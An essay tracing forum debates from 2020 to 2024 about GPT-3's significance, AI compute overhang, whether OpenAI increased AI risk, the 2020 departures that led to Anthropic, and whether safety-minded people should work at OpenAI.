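The best-known sceptic on LessWrong, nostalgebraist, was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and ran a Tumblr bot based on it. He published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (nostalgebraist, 2020) within days of GPT-3's release. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what large models of this type could do, whereas GPT-3 showed the same thing at a larger scale. GPT-3 didn't even do especially well on the standard tests that OpenAI had chosen to emphasise.

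nostalgebraist was also unsure that GPT-3 was learning anything from the prompt. In one of OpenAI's graphs, a single example helped, but further examples added little. In the arithmetic tests, OpenAI gave the model 50 solved problems first. He doubted that the fiftieth could teach it anything the first 49 hadn't, since a model that could already add wouldn't need the examples and one that couldn't was unlikely to learn from 50 of them. He was more impressed by the tests with invented words. GPT-3 had succeeded on all six, and he couldn't see why OpenAI had tried so few while testing less interesting tasks at length.

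In the most popular reply, Daniel Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had predicted with GPT-2 that larger models would become more general, and had now confirmed it. Gwern was ruder, comparing nostalgebraist to a journal's pedantic third reviewer. Another user, dxu, asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted beforehand for a model of this size, suspecting that he found the results unsurprising only because he had made no prediction. nostalgebraist said he would have expected steady improvement, with specially trained models still well ahead on most tasks, as they were. He pointed out that on many individual tests the curve was nearly flat by 175 billion parameters, or too noisy to read, even though the loss was still falling smoothly.

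This was a good objection to the usual argument from the scaling law, and he developed it in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), a draft from July that he published unfinished in November. He split the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by using more data and computing power.
2. This might continue until the model has found every pattern in text.
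3. A model that had found every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The model becomes smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three claims. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because the important abilities could all depend on the last small reduction in loss, which no affordable computer would achieve. Enthusiasts supported the fourth claim by pointing out that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought they were measuring this badly.

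The user nostalgebraist argued that prompting can make a language model look less capable than it is. Unlike a mouse that wants the food at the end of a maze, the model has no reason to show what it can do. It only continues text, so if the prompt looks like the work of someone who makes mistakes, a good continuation contains mistakes. Prompting can also exaggerate the benefit of size, because a larger model is better at guessing which task the user wants, and researchers may mistake this for being better at the task. An experiment by the user janus supported the argument. On French translation without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it didn't attempt a translation at all, so the examples helped mostly by making the task clear, not by improving its ability to translate. nostalgebraist also pointed out that BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most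 of OpenAI's tests after ordinary further training.

From this he predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine writing tasks, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. They would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and what ability they had would have little effect. By November he had added corrections, including early results from the BIG-Bench project in which some abilities appeared quite suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

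Nostalgebraist was right about the impact and the routine work. His prediction about reasoning has failed badly, since today's models do difficult mathematics and long programming jobs. The failure isn't quite clear-cut, because developers didn't rely on size alone. They also trained models to follow instructions and had them work through problems in writing before answering, and Gwern was already describing "really striking gains" from such techniques in 2022. But nostalgebraist's own point about prompting should have made him more cautious. If prompts hide much of what a model can do, poor reasoning in response to prompts is weak evidence that the model can't reason.

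### Jones and the overhang

Whether larger models would soon be dangerous also depended on how quickly anyone would build them. Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, made the boldest forecast, in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (July 2020). He used "overhang" to mean a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't realised it. Once somebody realises, the first serious attempt can be far more capable than anyone expects. Jones feared that GPT-3 would prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

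The case was mostly about money. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so a $1 billion project would take about 1% of that. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market. Computing could also become cheaper. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost around $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, against $25 for the most economical hardware if everything worked perfectly, which he didn't expect.

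He then looked for anything else that might stop a larger project:

- **Data.** A model 1,000 times larger would want about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The world's 130 million books would supply more than that.
- **Chips.** GPT-3 had used the equivalent of about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. Several projects 100 times larger could exhaust the supply, and expanding it would take longer than a few months.
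- **Running costs.** A model 1,000 times larger might cost $2 per page of output, which is still cheap compared with a person.
- **The scaling law.** Kaplan and colleagues expected their curves to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used.

The last of these looked like a serious problem for a hundredfold increase. Gwern replied that the breaking point was very uncertain and could be a hundred times higher, and that GPT-3 was still exactly on the curve. Other commenters doubted that there was demand. One wondered what Google would do with GPT-3, and how many people there could sign a $15 million cheque. Jones told another sceptic that even if there was a 30% chance that scaling would fail to pay, a company would be mad not to bet a billion dollars on it.

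Commenters on *Are we in an AI overhang?* also disagreed about whether to publicize it. When one user planned to share the argument on other sites, another objected that it was "essentially a persuasive essay" for competing with OpenAI, which the objector considered more altruistic than most AI groups. Jones answered that technology executives could easily work out that a rival had something they lacked. The objector replied that carmakers had been able to think of electric cars for 15 years and had still been slow to build them. LessWrong's moderators promoted the post anyway. One of them, habryka, explained that many people in the field already held this view, that stating it openly might help people coordinate, and that the post had already spread to the technology site Hacker News.

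Nine months later, nobody had announced a project close to 100 times larger. When a commenter asked Jones about this, he called his post "pretty 'shrill'" and said he regretted not making more concrete predictions. He had assumed his alarm was typical, but he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety. He still thought the money was available, but said that persuading the people who controlled it had turned out to be much harder than he had assumed, and that he was "not unhappy about this".

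Jones was right that companies could afford training runs using 100 times GPT-3's computing power, but those runs took years to arrive and Jones misjudged when companies would pay for them. The big rush came after ChatGPT, a product ordinary people could use, rather than after a research paper.

### How much did OpenAI speed things up?

OpenAI had changed little by building large language models first if Google was about to build them anyway. The first commenter under Jones's post was puzzled that Google hadn't already done so, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 uses. Gwern replied that Google's two AI laboratories had the hardware, money and people but didn't believe in scaling. In Gwern's account, Google Brain wanted practical results, while DeepMind expected to reach AGI by working out the brain's abilities one module at a time and had enough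 funding to be patient. OpenAI had a smaller budget and staff than DeepMind, so it made a startup's bet on scaling, which its rivals dismissed. Gwern thought competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

In the August 2020 LessWrong thread about OpenAI and existential risk, Gwern concluded that OpenAI had brought scaling forward by years, and that those years could be decisive. Veedrac disagreed, arguing that others would soon have followed the same path.

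There was evidence for both views. Google had needed only about half a year to build T5, a model some eight times larger than GPT-2, and had since built a translation system with 600 billion parameters, though such a system uses only some of its parameters on any given input. This suggested that Google was interested in size. But Gwern noted in late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, that no new model that used all its parameters on every input had passed even the 17 billion of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was older than GPT-3. When somebody asked him again two years after Jones's post, he replied that both Google laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling", and that DeepMind had done so fairly quickly.

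That change fits Gwern's account of what the laboratories believed before GPT-3. It also suggests that they needed little persuading, which supports Veedrac's argument, although OpenAI did persuade them. Nobody can know how long Google would have waited without GPT-3. The evidence for OpenAI's influence is much stronger for ChatGPT. According to Gwern's later notes, Google responded to ChatGPT by merging its two laboratories and ordering DeepMind to concentrate on building a competitor, which ended a separate line of research on general-purpose agents.

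Veedrac also argued that scaling early could make the world safer by avoiding a sudden jump later, and orthonormal had suggested that it reduced the chance of an overhang. Hardware keeps getting cheaper, so if everyone had ignored large models until 2030, the first company to try one could have gone from something like GPT-2 to a vastly more capable model in a single step. Building them as soon as they were affordable gave people a series of weaker systems to learn from. Jones had complained that much safety research seemed designed for hypothetical AI rather than the kind companies were building, and after GPT-3 researchers at least knew what to study.

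Developments since 2020 partly support this, because capabilities have grown through many successive models instead of one leap. But early scaling only closes the gap if it doesn't also speed up the supply of money and chips, and success with large models has greatly increased both. In the same thread, adamShimi raised a more basic problem by asking what happens if AGI arrives during the speed-up. Avoiding a jump in 2030 doesn't help if the faster route reaches AGI before then and nobody yet knows how to control it.

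## August 2020 to 2021: whether OpenAI raised the risk, whether to work there, and the departures

By the summer of 2020, the LessWrong user adamShimi was hearing friends who followed AI safety ask whether OpenAI was increasing the risk from AI, usually when discussing GPT-3 and how much OpenAI invested in capabilities research. adamShimi could find only one post about the question, Hoffman's from 2017, and thought things had probably changed since then. On August 11, adamShimi posted the question on LessWrong.

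People disagreed even about the question's wording. adamShimi had asked, "Is OpenAI increasing the existential risks related to AI?" Rohin Shah, who produced a newsletter on alignment research, read this as an accusation, while Daniel Filan and Ben Pace defended the wording. adamShimi then changed the question to whether OpenAI's work would *unintentionally* increase the risks, which assumed the company meant well. Most of the arguments in the thread didn't depend on anyone's motives, so the change mattered little at the time. But the new wording left out whether people could trust OpenAI's leaders, and distrust of them later became the main complaint of several people who left.

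### Why people held back

Vaniver, who had worked at MIRI and knew some of OpenAI's staff, doubted that users could settle the matter in public. People speak in public partly to work out what's true and partly to influence what others do. Someone who concludes that OpenAI is dangerous will want to change its leaders' minds, and a blunt public attack may make that harder. The people who know most are close to the company, so they have the most reason to be careful. Vaniver added that it's much harder to name three OpenAI researchers who are making the world more dangerous than three who are making it safer, and mentioned the social cost and even the researchers' personal safety. If this is right, what insiders wrote on the forums was probably more favorable to OpenAI than what they thought.

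Vaniver also thought the effects were too complicated to predict. Hoffman might be right that fear of DeepMind led to OpenAI's founding, and OpenAI might go on to build safe AI where DeepMind would have failed. If so, DeepMind's research would have increased the risk, but its existence would have reduced the risk, because OpenAI would not have been founded without it. Vaniver preferred to judge particular policies rather than a whole organisation. Giving everyone access to AI seemed harmful, for example, but OpenAI had already moved from promising widespread access to promising widespread benefits.

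Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong user, later gave an example of what insiders kept to themselves. By 2019 Dai had read a private Google document by Dario Amodei, "The Big Blob of Compute", which left Dai doubting that Amodei was careful enough about safety. Dai thought it would be bad manners to discuss a private document in public, so said nothing about it until 2023, when it was mostly of historical interest. Dai did post a question in 2019 asking why so much discussion was happening in private Google documents, and remembers Amodei's as one of the main reasons for asking. Amodei was running OpenAI's research in August 2020, so adamShimi's readers needed to know his views on safety.

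### Who would be doing what otherwise

The answer to adamShimi's question depends on what OpenAI is compared with. Vaniver used MIRI as an example. It could be compared with a world where everyone at MIRI vanishes, one where MIRI collapses and its staff find other jobs, or one where it has a little less money, and each comparison could give a different answer. adamShimi settled on a world in which OpenAI doesn't exist but its researchers do. David Manheim also raised the question of what to compare OpenAI with.

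Whether OpenAI's hiring raises the risk depends partly on what the people it hires would have done elsewhere. Suppose a safety researcher would otherwise work at a university without access to anything like GPT-3, and a capabilities researcher would otherwise do similar work at Google. Hiring the safety researcher adds to the world's safety research, while hiring the capabilities researcher mostly moves existing work from one company to another. OpenAI could then reduce the risk even if it employed several capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. But the same two hires increase the risk if OpenAI gives the capabilities researcher far more computing power than Google would have, and the safety researcher would have done equally good work at MIRI. For the people who built GPT-3, this second case seems closer to the truth, since according to Gwern, Google had the hardware in 2020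 but didn't believe in scaling.

Vaniver thought OpenAI mattered mainly through its effects on the people it hired, and described three:

- **Resources.** OpenAI gives researchers money and computing power. This helps if it goes to a Dr. Light, whose research makes the world safer, and hurts if it goes to a Dr. Wily, whose research does the opposite, unless Dr. Wily could have got just as much elsewhere.
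- **Direction.** Some researchers have good ideas and don't much mind what they're for. An employer can point them towards detecting cancer instead of guiding missiles, or persuade them to delay a release.
- **Osmosis.** Many researchers concentrate on technical problems and pick up their opinions about AI policy from colleagues, so it matters whom they have lunch with.

Vaniver couldn't say what these added up to, but believed that OpenAI devoted a larger share of its technical staff to reducing risks than DeepMind did, though a smaller share than MIRI. Vaniver advised people who take safety seriously to consider working there, especially on teams clearly devoted to it. The lunch argument gives people a reason to join even a laboratory they distrust, but colleagues who want to build larger models could also influence the safety researcher over lunch.

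Pace was more divided, and said his opinion could easily change. He thought people should hold any project that intends to build AGI to exceedingly high standards. OpenAI seemed to him to be trying to get there as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind's, and so might bring AGI closer. He also expected that he disagreed substantially with its decision-makers about alignment, which alone made him pessimistic. But GPT-2's staged release and the capped-profit structure had impressed him, because OpenAI seemed to be acting against its short-term interests. He was also grateful that it gave researchers such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah more support and more engineers than they would probably have had elsewhere, though both would leave within about six months.

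### OpenAI's recruitment post

In the autumn of 2020 Christiano was still hiring for his team. In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (2020), posted on the forums, he argued that GPT-3 was similar enough to a possible future AGI that researchers could now work on central alignment problems without relying on speculation. OpenAI was also selling access to GPT-3, so it had a commercial reason to want a model that tried to help its users rather than predict the next word of internet text. Christiano wrote that success would directly reduce existential risk and that this was not a warm-up problem.

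About 60% of the team's work was on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. The team was training models to summarise more text than a human trainer has time to read. Weaker models that read short passages helped people supervise stronger models that handled long passages. Another 20% of the work was applying simpler methods to OpenAI's product, and the rest was on problems nobody yet knew how to supervise. Around 70 people supplied the human judgments used in training.

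Christiano quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky calling the team's latest results "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". In the comments he added that Yudkowsky still thought the team was "pretty doomed", because in Yudkowsky's view it had only moved the hardest difficulties into the vaguest part of the plan. GPT-3 hadn't resolved this old disagreement between Christiano and MIRI.

A commenter called jbash had a different objection, doubting that anyone could define "helping" well enough to train a model to do it. jbash would rather buy the best possible text predictor than one "muddied" by OpenAI's idea of helpfulness. Christiano replied that imitating someone trying to help is better than imitating someone writing an article on the internet, and that few of OpenAI's customers wanted the article. He was right about the customers, as ChatGPT later showed. But training models to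 be helpful also made them much easier to sell, which weakens the claim that such work should count as safety work.

Christiano's team had seven members and planned to hire one or two more. For most readers, the question was whether to take another job at OpenAI and hope to join his team later or influence colleagues. Career advice on the forums was still encouraging. The EA Forum user Larks, who wrote a long annual guide for people donating to AI safety, concluded in December 2020 that OpenAI had too much money for individual donations to make much difference, but could be "an excellent place to apply to work". Larks also recommended the job board of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists. The board listed 80 positions in AI safety and related research at the time, and Larks thought sensible people should fill all of them.

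### The departures

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the research direction with Ilya Sutskever. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably do more research and less product development. This hinted at a disagreement, since OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, but the announcement was otherwise friendly. Sam Altman said he looked forward to working with the new project for years to come, and Amodei had told colleagues that they shared the same goal. Mira Murati became head of research, product and partnerships, with safety as a key part of her job.

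Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, shared the announcement on LessWrong the same day, in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* (2020), and asked whether anyone knew what the project was. Nobody who replied knew, so they worked out who else was leaving. Neel Nanda had seen on Twitter that Olah and Jack Clark, the head of policy, were leaving too. The user Nisan added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, whose names came from Gwern, and later found Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell through LinkedIn. The thread was small for such an event, with 69 karma and 13 comments when Longterm Wiki's *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* recorded it in 2026, and one of those comments was written four years after the post.

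adamShimi now thought it more likely that OpenAI was increasing the risk, and said the biggest uncertainty was what Christiano and his team would do. A user called Ofer answered that Christiano had announced his departure the day before. adamShimi was left wondering what alignment research remained at OpenAI and whether it would have any effect on the company's work towards AGI. ESRogs pointed out that Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left DeepMind in June, had recently joined to lead the alignment team.

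adamShimi also went back to the August thread and asked the people who had answered whether they had changed their minds. Veedrac had become more worried. SoerenMind hadn't, because Amodei had led the work on GPT-3. That was a sensible reply, as the people leaving were not simply OpenAI's conscience. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and McCandlish had helped to discover the scaling laws. If GPT-3 was a reason to think OpenAI dangerous, OpenAI was losing some of the people who had made it so. But they weren't giving up AI research, and on adamShimi's own baseline, in which the researchers exist whether or not OpenAI does, what mattered was what they did next.

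In 2021 they founded Anthropic, a San Francisco company led by Dario and Daniela Amodei. Nisan returned to *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* to report that about 90% of the people discussed there now worked at Anthropic, along with a few other safety people from OpenAI. Christiano instead founded the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation in Berkeley that continued his research on supervising AI.

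Larks told donors in December 2021 that most of OpenAI's safety team had left. Larks was puzzled by the reasons given, asking why they couldn't have done the safety work they wanted at OpenAI, and noticed that OpenAI didn't seem to have had replacements ready, apart from Leike. Holden Karnofsky had also left the board, in the year Open Philanthropy's grant ran out, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher, had joined it. Larks still thought OpenAI could be an excellent place to work, and said Anthropic, which was "highly safety aligned" and didn't need donations, could be a good one. Outsiders had little other information, and Larks had observed the year before that organisations were far keener to mention who had joined than who had left.

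### Why they left

Later accounts answer Larks's question fairly clearly. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book about OpenAI that Amodei wanted to build GPT-3 as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the lead would give his team time to make it safe. Altman turned it into a commercial product instead. Hao writes that Amodei and others told individual board members that Altman had let opponents of this decision and of the Microsoft deal believe they had a say until it was too late. People around the Amodeis heard them describe his tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Hao adds that Amodei wanted more control for himself, and that the group felt it had to hurry because its own scaling laws implied that competing would soon cost much more.

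Amodei's public explanations are milder but compatible with this. NDTV summarises his reasons as a different vision for AI, a wish to follow his own principles, and a strong belief in scaling. He was blunter in 2026, when he asked why anyone would argue with someone they "don't trust", according to a Business Insider headline reproduced in PulseAugur's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei cites lack of trust in Sam Altman*. Amodei has an interest in this version, since he runs OpenAI's rival. But it fits the accounts of people who left later for other reasons. It also explains why he couldn't do the same work inside OpenAI, because someone who plans to build fast and release slowly has to control the releases.

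### Safety leaders or accelerationists?

Anthropic's supporters often described its founders as the people who had led safety at OpenAI. When someone did this on LessWrong, one commenter called it misleading because Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another said it was true, since he had also led safety efforts and written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known research agenda. A third cited his LinkedIn page, which showed that he ran the safety team from 2016 to 2018, then became director and later vice president of research. So the description is accurate for his first two years but omits his most important work in the next two.

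Remmelt Ellen, who helped run a training programme for safety researchers, went much further in an EA Forum essay, arguing that the founders had been moderate accelerationists all along. They scaled up GPT-3 although some colleagues wanted to go more gradually, and published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper, which showed competitors what to do. Then they started another company that competed on capabilities. Ellen guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and thought Amodei's circle was responsible for much of that.

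The founders have a real defence. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values, and alignment researchers couldn't have learned much from a model that barely made sense. Christiano has argued that early scaling also reduced the hardware overhang. In hindsight, he guesses that this reduction did more good than all the extra safety work people would have done if progress had been slower. Anthropic also showed some restraint, which suggests that it cared about more than winning. It trained the first version of its language model, Claude, in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

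Ellen called his essay a case against Anthropic, not a balanced analysis, and he gave the founders' technical safety research almost no weight because he doubts that anyone can control AGI. Readers who think the research is valuable can reasonably reach a different verdict. But his point about publication is hard to answer, because Amodei's plan depended on keeping a lead and his team published the results that helped others catch up. Anthropic's restraint with Claude didn't last either, and by April 2023 the company was telling investors that it would spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic's record so far supports Hoffman's 2017 warning about new competitors better than Christiano's reply to it, although nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without a rival that talked so much about safety.

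Some people in the community had to decide whether to invest their own money in an AI laboratory. Dai turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first round, at a valuation of $1 billion, to avoid suggesting that another AI laboratory was a good idea. Years later, when Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion, one LessWrong user told Dai that such a small investment would have made no difference. Another disagreed, arguing that much of Anthropic's early talent had joined because safety people seemed to endorse it. This applies Vaniver's argument about lunch and hiring to investors' reputations.

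### Whether to advertise the jobs

Kokotajlo, who had asked about Amodei's project in 2020, later joined OpenAI's governance team. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly when AGI was near, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. Leike also left that spring.

In July 2024, the old debate about working at OpenAI turned to whether its jobs should be advertised. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that the company no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt. It had promised 20% of its computing power to Leike's team, provided far less, and disbanded the team when he left. It had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. Raemon guessed that most of the people who left around 2020 were bound by such agreements too, so their silence was not evidence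 that they had been content. Forum users in 2021 could not have known this, and some, like Larks, had tried to make sense of the polite explanations for the departures.

Raemon didn't think everyone should refuse to work there. A person with a clear plan, good judgment and a firm sense of what safety research is for might do some good, but listing the jobs on a job board can't select for those qualities. Others might end up with a distorted idea of AI safety and become worse researchers. Vaniver's 2020 advice is weak for this reason, since people who join to influence their colleagues may be influenced by them instead.

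Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to existential safety. He said the board had already limited its OpenAI listings to security jobs and direct safety work, and that a listing was not an endorsement. He argued that even if OpenAI was reckless, the world was better off if nobody could steal its models. Raemon did not dispute the security jobs but put a 60% chance on one advertised "alignment" position being mostly capabilities work with a safety label, and asked what would persuade Barnes to stop listing such a job. Barnes said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year. Raemon thought Barnes was still trusting OpenAI's job descriptions too much, given its broken promise about computing power, but the condition at least tested what a team did after people had joined it.
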